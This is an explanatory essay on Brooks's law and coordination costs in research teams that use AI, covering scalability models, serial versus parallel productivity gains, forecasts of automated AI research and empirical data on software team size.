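# Coordination Costs and Brooks's Law in Research Teams That Use AI

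## Brooks's law and what it says about teams

Brooks's law is the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The American computer scientist Fred Brooks proposed it in a 1975 book on managing programmers, and it has become shorthand for the more general problem that people who work together have to spend time coordinating. They explain things to one another, agree on a direction, review each other's work and wait for decisions. The time and resources this takes are the team's coordination cost.

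AI tools give the problem a new form, because they make individual programmers and researchers faster without adding anyone to the team. A research team whose members each work three times as fast may not produce results three times as fast, so individual and team speedup need separate measures. Individual speedup is how many times faster one person completes their own tasks with AI than without it. Team speedup is how many times more finished, usable output the whole team produces per unit of time with AI than without it. The two would be equal if coordination took no time. Brooks explained why coordination does take time and why it slows large teams most.

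### Where the law comes from

Brooks based the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) on his years at IBM. In 1964 he became manager of Operating System/360 (OS/360), the software for the company's new System/360 family of computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including writers, clerks and machine operators. He estimated the total effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 man-years. The system was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform very well until several releases after the first.

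Brooks blamed many such failures on the man-month, the work one person does in a month, which managers used to estimate jobs. By this measure, three people could finish a 12-man-month job in four months, and twelve people could finish it in one. The wage bill is the same either way, but the work goes that quickly only when the workers do not need to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. Brooks gave three reasons why programming is different.

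Newcomers have to be trained by people who are already doing the work. Each newcomer must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan, so the training effort rises in proportion to the number of people who join. In an extract from *The Mythical Man-Month* that *Datamation* printed before the book was published, Brooks (1974) reported two estimates from other managers. V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought that a large project could sustain staff growth of about 30% a year before its informal structure began to suffer. F. J. Corbató of MIT expected a long project to see 20% of its staff turn over every year, so some training would continue throughout the project.

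Communication grows faster than headcount. If every part of a job has to fit with every other part, the amount of communication depends on the number of pairs of people. Each of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying these counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Some questions have to be settled by three or more people at once, and the number of possible groups grows much faster, to almost 2 to the power *n*.

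| People | Possible pairs | Links per person | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 1,048,555 |

These are counts of possible links, not of hours spent communicating. If every pair in a team of 20 needed to talk for an hour a week, each member would spend 19 hours talking, close to half of a 40-hour week. If one member led the team and the other 19 needed to talk only to the lead, the team would use 19 links instead of 190, though the lead would have little time for anything else. Brooks wrote only that there "may be" communication across each link, and he held that the purpose of organisation is to reduce how much communication people need.

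The managers of OS/360 decided that every programmer should see everything, in a shared project workbook. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and every recipient had to file about 150 pages of changes a day. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should instead know exactly how their part connects to the others but not see how the other parts work inside. Brooks called relying on this a recipe for disaster in 1975, but conceded in the 1995 anniversary edition of his book that Parnas had been right. So a team can grow without its communication growing as fast as the number of pairs of members, provided that someone can divide the work cleanly.

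Some tasks have steps that must happen in sequence, so adding workers does not speed them up. Brooks compares them to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women the manager assigns. His software example is debugging, much of which is sequential. His rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, so a tool that only wrote code, even instantly, would leave five-sixths of the schedule in place. AI tools now help with planning and testing too, which makes that fraction a poor guide to the present, but the work they do not speed up still limits how much time they can save.

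### How far the law holds

Brooks illustrated the law with a calculation. Three people have four months for a job of 12 man-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two man-months of work. That leaves seven man-months of work for five people with one month to go. The manager also has to redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

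Brooks's conclusion is stronger than his numbers support. The original three people, left alone, would finish at the end of the fifth month. Five people with seven man-months of work left at the end of the third month would finish about 1.4 months later, more than two weeks ahead of the original three. That gain disappears only if redividing the work and the extra testing take another three man-months, and Brooks gave no figure for either.

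He also considered the case in which the whole estimate was half what it should have been, so that 18 man-months remain after the second month and the manager adds six people. He left this calculation to the reader, but had no doubt that the original three would finish sooner on their own. They would need until the end of the eighth month. If all three instead stopped work for a month to train the six newcomers, nine people would then face 18 man-months of work and could finish at the end of the fifth month. To delay them until the end of the eighth, expanding the team would have to take up another 27 man-months of effort, which seems implausible when the entire job requires only 24.

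The software engineer Steve McConnell raised a similar objection from experience in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999). He argued that projects often run far later than their managers believe, so newcomers have more time to become useful than anyone expects. He also thought a month of training was absurd for a project only two months old. He questioned what "later" is measured against, because when a team misses a date it could never have met, the newcomers are blamed for a bad estimate. He accepted that adding staff does harm after some point in every project, but he placed that point much nearer the end than Brooks's law implies.

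Brooks introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and in 1995 he defended it only as a rough first approximation. By then he could cite a simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, in which adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it. The three causes are more useful than the law itself, because each can be present or absent in a given team.

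### Conceptual integrity and the surgical team

If the trouble comes from the number of people who have to agree, a manager can try to reduce that number without reducing the number who work. Brooks based his remedies on this idea. He thought the most important quality of a system was conceptual integrity, meaning that it follows one coherent design. He also thought such a design has to come from one person or a very few people who agree. He therefore wanted a small group of architects to specify what the user sees and a larger group of implementers to decide how to make it work.

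Brooks had learned this from a mistake on OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people and said they could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 people, who would otherwise sit idle, and promised to deliver on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, taking as long as the smaller group had asked for, and their work was of lower quality. He estimated that the resulting lack of coherence added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and the smaller group's estimate was never tested, but it is a direct example of a much larger group failing to save time.

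For the programming, Brooks took up a proposal by Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM, for a "surgical team" of ten. A chief programmer, the surgeon, designs the program and writes the code. A copilot knows all of the code, discusses the design and could take over. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Two ordinary programmers who disagree have to negotiate, but on this team the surgeon decides. Twenty such teams would employ 200 people, but only the 20 surgeons would have to agree on the design, which reduces the possible pairs from 19,900 to 190. In 1975 the only evidence Brooks could point to was one small trial, which had gone extremely well.

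Brooks also saw that large teams existed because small ones were too slow. If ten programmers had built OS/360, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and less communication had made them another seven times as productive, they would still have needed about ten years to do 5,000 man-years of work. By then the product might have been obsolete.

### Faster people instead of more people

Individual speedup changes that last calculation. If Brooks's ten programmers became three times faster again, and coordination did not hold them back, they would need a little over three years. A team that speeds up like this has no newcomers to train and no new pairs of people, so two of the three causes behind Brooks's law do not apply, at least in their original form. Work that has to happen in sequence remains, and so do the team's existing links.

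AI may make each link between colleagues take more work, because people who produce more give others more to read, check and combine. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an "AI-era Brooks's Law", in which each person's faster output adds to everyone else's integration work, so AI favours smaller and more autonomous teams. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that coordinating with a colleague takes more effort as the colleague's output rises. The assumption is plausible where people review each other's work line by line, but much less so where they exchange only a short summary or a finished component.

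In software teams, the issue is visible in the pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it enters the shared codebase. More and more of these changes come from agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input, using tools such as a code editor. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex moved from research demonstrations into production use between 2024 and 2026. The paper quotes an industry report from Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% more time spent reviewing them. The association does not establish that AI caused either increase, and merged pull requests are not the same as useful output, but measures of individual speedup leave out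 the time reviewers spend.

The surgical team could also take a new form, with AI agents in the supporting roles. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) examines a "one-person squad" inside an established company, in which an experienced engineer assigns distinct jobs to several agents and keeps the high-stakes decisions. The engineer acts as an orchestrator, dividing the task and combining the results. The squad has no pairs of people who need to coordinate, but the engineer also has no colleague to catch mistakes.

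Work with AI agents may still require coordination. The software developer Wes McKinney, who runs many coding agents in parallel, writes that Brooks's pair problem "changes shape": separate agent sessions can produce contradictory plans, which a human then has to reconcile. In his experience, the scarce resource is still the one Brooks identified, a person who can hold the whole design in mind and reject what does not belong in it.

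### Research teams

Brooks wrote about programming, not research. He set aside a third of the schedule for planning, and warned that this was barely enough for a solid specification and did not cover research or the exploration of totally new techniques. He later came to think that his argument applied beyond programming. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) saw some truth in the view that the book is mainly about how people in teams make things.

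Research teams differ from software teams mainly in that they know less in advance about what they will end up making. Software goals also move, since users change their minds once they see a working program, but an experiment can show that the question was wrong or that a side result matters more than the original aim. "Late" then has no clear meaning, so Brooks's law is hard to apply literally, but the underlying coordination costs remain. An architect cannot fix the design at the start and leave others to carry it out, and a division of labour may stop making sense within a month. Each surprising result requires a new decision about what to do next. If AI lets a team get results three times as fast, it faces these decisions more often, and a team that sets its direction at a weekly meeting will spend more of its time waiting or working on something it is about to drop.

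Research also has an advantage here, because two people can pursue rival ideas for weeks with hardly any contact. Their work never has to run together as a single program. They need each other mainly to compare results, which may be where AI currently helps least. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which one participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". The paper proposes two explanations: researchers working with AI produce more than their colleagues can take in and evaluate, and each builds up context with the model that the others do not share. The pilot was too small to establish either explanation. Both effects would slow a team of fixed size whose members had all become faster, a case that Brooks's law does not cover.

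## Models of how individual speed becomes team speed

A research group can gain capacity by hiring or by making its members faster, but only hiring adds links between colleagues. Software engineers, computer performance specialists and economists have built models that relate individual capacity to joint output, mostly before AI tools existed. In these models, a group of *N* people generally achieves less than *N* times as much as one person. The models differ in how coordination costs grow, and for a team with AI tools that difference can matter more than whether its members work three or ten times faster.

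### Output and team size

Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a team spends a share *c* of the week on each colleague. In a team of *n* people everyone has *n* − 1 colleagues, so a share 1 − *c*(*n* − 1) of the week remains for the work itself. Counting one person's undisturbed week as one unit, the team's weekly output is

*n*(1 − *c*(*n* − 1)).

With *c* = 0.02, each colleague takes up 48 minutes of a 40-hour week.

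| People | Share of week left for work | Team output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 62% | 12.4 |
| 25 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 22% | 8.8 |

The eleventh member adds 0.6 of a person's output, the twenty-first adds 0.2, and the twenty-seventh reduces the total. Output peaks at (1 + *c*)/(2*c*), or 25.5 people, when coordination takes up about half of everyone's week. Halving *c* roughly doubles both the best team size and the output at that size, so a manager whose estimate of *c* is off by a factor of two will misjudge the best size by about the same factor.

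The formula assumes that everyone works with everyone else. If each person worked closely with at most six others, coordination would never take more than 12% of the week, and output would keep rising in proportion to headcount. The formula is also unrealistic for very large teams. It gives an output of zero for 51 people, but people would start skipping meetings long before coordination took up their whole week.

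### Gunther's universal scalability law

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, studied the same problem in machines, where 32 processors do less than 32 times the work of one. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, a 2008 paper on his universal scalability law, *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), gives the formula

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)),

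where *C* is the output of *N* workers relative to one.

The term with *a* stands for contention, the time workers lose waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. In a research team that might be a shared instrument, or a lead who has to approve every change. The term with *b* stands for coherency, which in a computer is the delay from keeping separate copies of the same data consistent. In a team, it is the time people spend keeping their understanding of the project consistent with everyone else's. This time grows with the number of pairs of people, as in Brooks's argument.

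If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, an older rule about computers, and output levels off at 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.05, for example, no number of workers could do more than 20 times the work of one. If *b* is greater than zero, output eventually falls. To find the peak, consider the time a fixed job takes, as a share of the time one worker would need. This is 1/*C*, which rearranges to

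(1 − *a*)/*N* + (*a* − *b*) + *bN*.

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the last term grows, but their product stays the same. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the job takes the least time when (1 − *a*)/*N* = *bN*. The best team size is therefore the square root of (1 − *a*)/*b*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.001, the best size is about 31 workers, who do nine times the work of one. A hundred workers would do 6.3 times the work of one, slightly less than ten workers would.

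Gunther himself applied the law to programmers in *Modeling the Mythical Man-Month* (2007). In his model, round-table meetings set a minimum length for the schedule, and one-to-one conversations lengthen it again once the team is too large. With conversations taking up roughly 15 minutes of every hour, he found that the best team size was between two and three programmers. A reader objected that a lone programmer may write code quickly but has nobody to catch the errors. Gunther replied that the post was mainly meant to show that his formula could also describe delays, so his example is a poor basis for deciding how many people to hire.

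The objection concerns gains from collaboration that the law leaves out. Two researchers who catch each other's mistakes, or who know different methods, may achieve more than twice what either would alone. But as *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) explains, output in this formula always grows more slowly than headcount while *a* is positive. The formula can produce such gains only with a negative *a*, which would mean that queueing saves time.

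A team's speed also depends on whether different pairs can talk at the same time. The blog post *optimal team size* (2016) combines Amdahl's law with communication time for every pair, but adds all of that time to the length of the project, as if the whole team stopped work whenever two members talked. Suppose a job would take one person 2,000 hours and each pair has to talk for two hours. If different pairs can talk at once, as in Gunther's formula, the best team has about 32 people and finishes 16 times as fast as one person. If everyone has to stop for each conversation, the best team has ten people and is about seven times as fast.

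Both formulas also hold the job fixed while the team grows. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, another 2008 paper, compares Amdahl's law with Gustafson's rule, which lets the amount of work grow with the number of processors. If 5% of the work is serial, 20 processors are about ten times as fast as one on a fixed job, but 19 times as productive under Gustafson's rule. Larger research groups often take on more questions instead of answering one question sooner, which brings them closer to Gustafson's case. Even so, truly linear speedup has proved difficult to achieve in practice, according to the same paper.

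*A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) recommends that engineers estimate *a* and *b* by running the same workload on different numbers of processors and fitting the curve. A research director cannot do the same by repeating a project with a larger team, because the results of the first run would already be known. Estimates for teams therefore require comparing different teams on different projects, where the larger teams may also have the harder problems.

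How a manager divides staff into teams can matter as much as how many staff there are. In *The Effect of Communication Overhead on Software Maintenance Project Staffing*, Di Penta, Harman and colleagues used data from two commercial projects, one with 46 people and 84 packages of work and the other with 20 people and 108 packages. They let communication overhead grow with the logarithm of team size, with the number of pairs, or with the number of pairs and threes, and used a search algorithm to look for the fastest way to assign people. As overhead increased, the algorithm split the staff into more and smaller teams, averaging fewer than two people in the 46-person project and fewer than three in the 20-person project. Because the teams were so small, the formulas for pairs and for pairs and threes gave similar completion times. But the model counted only communication within teams, so splitting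 people up added no overhead. It also assumed that everyone was equally skilled at every task, which is reasonable for routine maintenance but much less so for research.

### Adding people partway through a project

These formulas compare established teams. Brooks's law is about the period when newcomers still need training, so a model of it has to follow a project through time. *Lessons learned from modeling the dynamics of software development* (1988), a working paper by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, describes what they learned from a simulation that Brooks cited in 1995. The simulation is a system dynamics model, in which quantities such as staff, unfinished work and schedule pressure affect one another over time. To study Brooks's law, the researchers gave newcomers a learning period and counted the extra training and communication as work.

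Adding people to a late project always raised its cost, but it delayed the project only when the newcomers reduced the team's output by more than they contributed before the project ended. Brooks concluded that adding people early is much safer than adding them late, because newcomers set the work back immediately and take weeks to make up for it.

A simple example shows how adding a person can raise a project's cost without delaying it. Suppose a newcomer produces nothing for a month and takes up half of a colleague's time, then works at full speed. After a month the project is half a person-month behind where it would have been, and the newcomer needs two more weeks to make that up. If the project had more than six weeks left when the newcomer joined, it finishes sooner; if it had less, it finishes later. Either way, the company has paid for a month of training that produced no software.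 If AI tools cut the learning period to a week, the break-even point would fall from six weeks to a week and a half.

Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, used the model to simulate the staffing of an actual project and test how far people and months were interchangeable in it. Abdel-Hamid also used the model in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation*, and found that the rates at which people leave, join and become useful could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. Even a team that stays the same size can therefore lose a good deal of time to training.

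Later simulations gave more weight to the order of tasks. *Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999) also found that adding staff always raised a project's costs, but delayed it only when enough of its tasks had to be done in sequence. The point up to which adding people helped varied by project.

Madachy's *Software Process Concurrence* describes how much of a task can start before the task it depends on is finished. Builders cannot start the second floor of a ten-storey building until the first is complete, whereas programmers translating an existing application into another language can begin almost all of the work at once. Most software falls between these extremes. In his example of a personnel system designed from scratch, designers can start only 26% of their work when the analysts have finished 55% of the requirements. Hiring more designers at that point would achieve little,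 but making the analysts faster would help because the designers would get their work sooner. This is one reason speed can be worth more than headcount.

Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, got a less dramatic result than either Brooks's law or its critics would suggest. They simulated eight developers of mixed experience, each of whom spent an hour a week with each of three to six colleagues. In the simulation without new hires, a project planned for 12 months took just over 24. When the manager decided after the eighth month to hire four more people, it finished only marginally earlier. This is a little surprising, because a rough calculation from the paper's skill levels and meeting times suggests that four recruits could save three or four months. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size.

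### When everyone works faster

When AI speeds up a team that keeps the same members, the size of the gain depends on how coordination changes as output rises. Suppose each member spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on solo work and 10 on coordination, and AI makes the solo work three times faster.

If coordination takes a fixed number of hours per week, everyone still has 30 hours for solo work and gets three times as much done, so the team speedup is 3.

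If coordination takes a fixed number of hours per unit of output, what used to be a week's output takes 10 hours of solo work and the same 10 hours of coordination. The team can do that twice in a 40-hour week, so its speedup is 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with coordination as the part that AI does not speed up. Even if solo work took no time, the team could produce only four times as much, because coordination alone would fill the week.

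Coordination could also grow faster than output, for instance if each new piece of work had to be checked against every other piece. Suppose weekly coordination hours rise with the square of output. If the team speedup is *g*, solo work takes 10*g* hours and coordination takes 10*g*² hours, so

10*g* + 10*g*² = 40.

The solution is *g* ≈ 1.56. With instant solo work, *g* could rise only to 2, since coordination would then take all 40 hours.

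| Speedup of solo work | Coordination fixed per week | Fixed per unit of output | Growing with the square of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.39 |
| 3 times | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| 10 times | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.86 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The hours in these examples are invented, but a team could check its calendar to see which column it resembles. If solo work were three times faster, coordination would take 25% of the week in the first case, 50% in the second, and 61% in the third.

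Real teams show a mix of these patterns. A weekly status meeting need not get longer when people have more to report, at least up to a point. Code review takes a roughly fixed amount of time per change, since someone has to read each one. Coordination time that grows quadratically is most plausible where many people alter the same files or the same experimental design, and dividing the work cleanly would remove much of it.

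The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with coordination, which is too pessimistic if AI can summarise discussions, check changes or find conflicts between them. In the case with a fixed cost per unit of output, making coordination 1.5 times faster would raise the team speedup from 2 to 2.4 and the ceiling from 4 to 6. But if faster solo work produced more mistakes for colleagues to find, each unit would need more than the original 10 hours of coordination. Neither effect depends on team size.

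### Waiting for a decision

Coordination can delay work even when it takes little of anyone's time. Suppose a researcher spends ten days on an experiment, then needs a decision from a weekly group meeting before starting the next one. If the experiment is equally likely to end at any point in the week, the average wait is 3.5 days, so each cycle averages 13.5 days. If AI makes the researcher three times faster, the experiment takes 3.3 days and the cycle averages 6.8, so the researcher completes about twice as many cycles. Even if the experiment took no time at all, the 3.5-day wait would limit the researcher to about 3.9 times as many cycles as before.

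Speeding up experiments can help even less if every experiment starts right after a meeting and always takes the same time. A ten-day experiment misses the meeting on day 7 and has to wait for the one on day 14. Shortening it to eight days changes nothing. Shortening it to either three days or three hours lets the researcher start the next one on day 7, a speedup of 2.

A researcher who alternates between two such projects recovers much of the loss by working on one while the other waits. Before AI, that person would finish an experiment every ten days. With solo work three times faster, they would finish one about every 3.4 days, a speedup of 2.9. The second project helps only if it is as worthwhile as the first and switching between them takes little time. Each project also still spends about half of its time waiting for a decision, so a group with one urgent question would do better to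 meet more often. If it could decide within half a day on average, a researcher with a single project would be 3.5 times as fast as before.

Waits for a decision are longer when the person who decides is already busy. Suppose a lead works 40 hours a week, receives 12 requests a week and spends an average of an hour on each. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a request waits an average of 26 minutes before the lead gets to it. If the team sends 36 requests a week, the lead is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is nine working hours, 21 times as long for three times as many requests. At 40 requests a week the queue would grow without limit, so the lead would have to delegate, spend less time on each request or stop deciding some things.

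### Smaller teams

Individual speed can make up for a smaller team. With *c* = 0.02 and a fixed amount of coordination per week, five people produce 4.6 units at the old speed and 9.2 when they work twice as fast, while ten people at the old speed produce 8.2. The faster team of five produces more than the team of ten because its members spend 8% of their time coordinating, compared with 18% in the larger team.

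This result also depends on how coordination responds to output.

| Team | Old speed | Double speed, coordination fixed per week | Double speed, fixed per unit of output | Double speed, growing with the square of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 4.6 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 people | 8.2 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 12.1 |
| 25 people | 13.0 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 15.6 |

If coordination grows with the square of output, the five faster people no longer match the ten slower ones. In every case, ten people with AI produce more than five people with AI, so the table doesn't support halving a team that wants as much output as possible. The table does suggest that large teams will gain less from AI. If each unit of output takes a fixed amount of coordination time, doubling the speed of solo work raises output by 85% for five people but only 35% for 25, because the larger team was already spending almost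 half of its time on coordination. If coordination time is fixed per week, teams of every size gain equally and the best size does not change.

The comparison treats people as interchangeable. A research group of five may lack someone who knows the statistics or can run the equipment, and doubling everyone's speed does not fill that gap unless AI can supply the missing skill.

### Serial and parallel gains

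Saying that AI makes a research organisation "four times more productive" could mean that it is like having the same people working four times faster, or like having four times as many people. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates these with two thought experiments. The serial gain is the number *X* at which a company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, *X* times faster without them. The parallel gain is the number *X* at which it would be indifferent between having its AI tools and being *X* times larger, with new staff who are as skilled and as familiar with the company as the present ones.

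A parallel gain of four is worth much less than a serial gain of four. The imaginary newcomers in a parallel gain need no training, so that part of Brooks's argument does not apply, but they still have to coordinate, avoid repeating each other's work and wait for steps that must come first. A serial gain of four makes people four times faster at everything, including meetings, which is more than a coding tool provides. In the example with 30 hours of solo work and 10 hours of coordination, making solo work three times faster produced a serial gain of only 2 when coordination took a fixed amount of time per unit of output.

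Redwood Research also estimates how a serial gain would affect AI progress. Its rough formula for progress in algorithms is the serial gain to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, a serial gain of 4 would make this progress about 2.15 times faster. The author attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which gives an overall speedup of 1.75. The author also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for the serial gain somewhat plausible, which would change the 2.15 to about 1.5 or 2.6. The formula takes the serial gain as given, so anyone starting from individual coding speedups has to adjust them for coordination costs first.

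A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post objects that neither thought experiment captures how AI changes the work people choose to do. The reader argues that even very fast humans writing code by hand would produce less of it than ordinary humans with AI, because code would still take them considerable effort, and they would spend more of their time on other things. The objection seems right, and it makes the question harder for employees to answer. The answer would still be meaningful, since a company could compare how much useful research it would get done in each case.

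### Stepping on toes

To compare a parallel gain (more people) with a serial one (faster work), forecasters need to know how much speed a given number of extra people is worth. Most use the economist Charles Jones's idea of "stepping on toes", which is that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's results. In his 1995 growth model, which the research group Epoch AI sets out in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ (lambda). If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is smaller, *N* people working at once achieve only as much as one person working *N* to the power λ times as fast, and this shortfall is the parallelisation penalty.

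| λ | 10 researchers equal one at | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 178 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 25 times | 126 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 7.9 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |

With λ = 0.7, a company that grew fourfold would gain as much as if its staff had become 2.6 times faster. By Redwood's formula, that would speed up research by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.15.

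Recent models of automated AI research use the same exponent, λ, but do not always apply it to the same quantity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, applies it to labour and computing power combined, so when λ is below 1, doubling both less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to the combined output of many research tasks, some of which only humans can do. Researchers therefore cannot simply copy a value of λ from one model into another.

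There is also little evidence for any particular value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes λ = 0.75 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it. Combined with rapid growth in AI research effort, this value gives a forecast in which the level of technology rises about fiftyfold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

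That forecast changes little with λ. The same work sets a second exponent, β, for how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ = 1, the historical record implies β = 3.1, and with λ = 0.75, the work uses β = 2.4. Long-run growth in this kind of model depends on the ratio λ/β, which is 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. The value of λ matters much more for a sudden change in research effort. If effort rose a hundredfold overnight, progress would at first become 100 times faster with λ = 1 and 32 times faster with λ = 0.75.

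*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a discussion of an older forecast, reports that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by two to five years, depending on the other settings. The delay is quite modest, given that an exponent of 0.1 would make 1,000 researchers worth only one researcher working at double speed.

A single exponent probably can't describe groups of every size either. In the example with *c* = 0.02, going from 5 people to 10 raises output as if λ were 0.83, and going from 10 to 20 raises it as if λ were 0.60. Going from 20 to 40 lowers output, which no positive λ can represent. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) allows for this by using two values, 0.7 for an increase from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for an increase from 4,000 to 200,000. The fiftyfold increase then multiplies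 speed by about 3.2, barely more than the 3.1 from the fivefold increase. The author chose these values to penalize large numbers of researchers fairly heavily and did not estimate them from data.

Jones's exponent, λ, covers duplicated work between companies as well as coordination within a team. Two companies that do not talk to each other may spend a year on the same idea, which lowers the economy-wide λ. A research team can avoid much of that duplication, but only by spending time telling people what their colleagues are doing. Subtracting the hours spent in meetings and then applying an economy-wide λ would count part of the loss twice.

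### A limit on parallel research

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the exponent is misleading for very large numbers of researchers. With λ = 0.7, a million people would equal one person working about 16,000 times as fast, and enough people could produce any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

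He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing research among many workers and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could use it to test several changes at once. He argues that useful research effort at any given time depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

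The effect of automating research with AI would then depend on how fast parallelization technology improves relative to growth in the supply of AI researchers. If it at least keeps pace, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

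Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training, so a company might see a large one-time increase in how many researchers it can use at once. But copies that start out the same tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

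He calls the size of this limit an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to duplicate work or require more effort to coordinate than their contribution is worth. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which the historical growth data combine.

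## Records of team size and output in software and science

The models in the previous section depend on how much output a team loses as it grows, and many assume a figure. Researchers have tried to measure this loss from records of real projects, but the team sizes in those records were not random. Managers give harder projects more people, and successful open-source projects attract more volunteers. Large teams can therefore look less or more productive for reasons unrelated to coordination. Most of the records also predate AI tools, so they show how much output teams lost to coordination before individual work became faster.

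### Commercial software

Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, has several times used its database of completed projects to compare small and large teams. *4 Key Studies on Team Size* (Pendergrass, 2019) summarises the results. In 1997 Doug Putnam examined 491 projects and found that teams of three to seven people did best on systems with 35,000 to 95,000 lines of new or changed code. In 2012 Kate Armel compared teams of four or fewer with teams of five or more, across nearly 1,060 projects. The median team had 2.1 full-time staff in the smaller group and 8.5 in the larger one. On large projects, the larger teams cost four times as much and produced three times as many defects, while saving little time.

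Putnam studied the question again in December 2018, using 390 applications of 10,000 or 20,000 lines. Teams of nine or more finished about 30% sooner than teams averaging fewer than four, but their projects cost 350% more and had 500% more defects. If cost is proportional to person-months, the larger teams had about 6.4 times as many people and worked 1.4 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.2, far below the 0.7 or 0.75 that many forecasters use for research. On projects of 100,000 lines, which might be easier to divide, QSM found that large teams finished only about six days sooner than small ones, in 8.92 months rather than 9.12. Putnam and Myers even claimed in *Familiar Metric Management* that a small team finishes the same project sooner than a large one.

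These comparisons wrongly treat projects with the same number of lines as equally difficult. A 10,000-line program that controls a weapon may take three times as many hours of work as a 10,000-line website. If a manager assigns three times as many people to the weapon program and they lose no time to coordination, both projects will take equally long. In the database, the larger team would appear to have cost three times as much and saved no time, which is roughly the pattern QSM found.

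This may well have affected QSM's results. Don Beckett, a consultant at the company, compared the best and worst performers among nearly 600 projects and found that the best teams were on average less than a quarter the size of the worst. But according to slides for the US defence industry association NDIA (2011), the worst performers were mostly military projects, and they had also spent less time on design and had not tracked defects during development. The slides' argument that the nature of military work cannot fully explain the poor results is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from team size.

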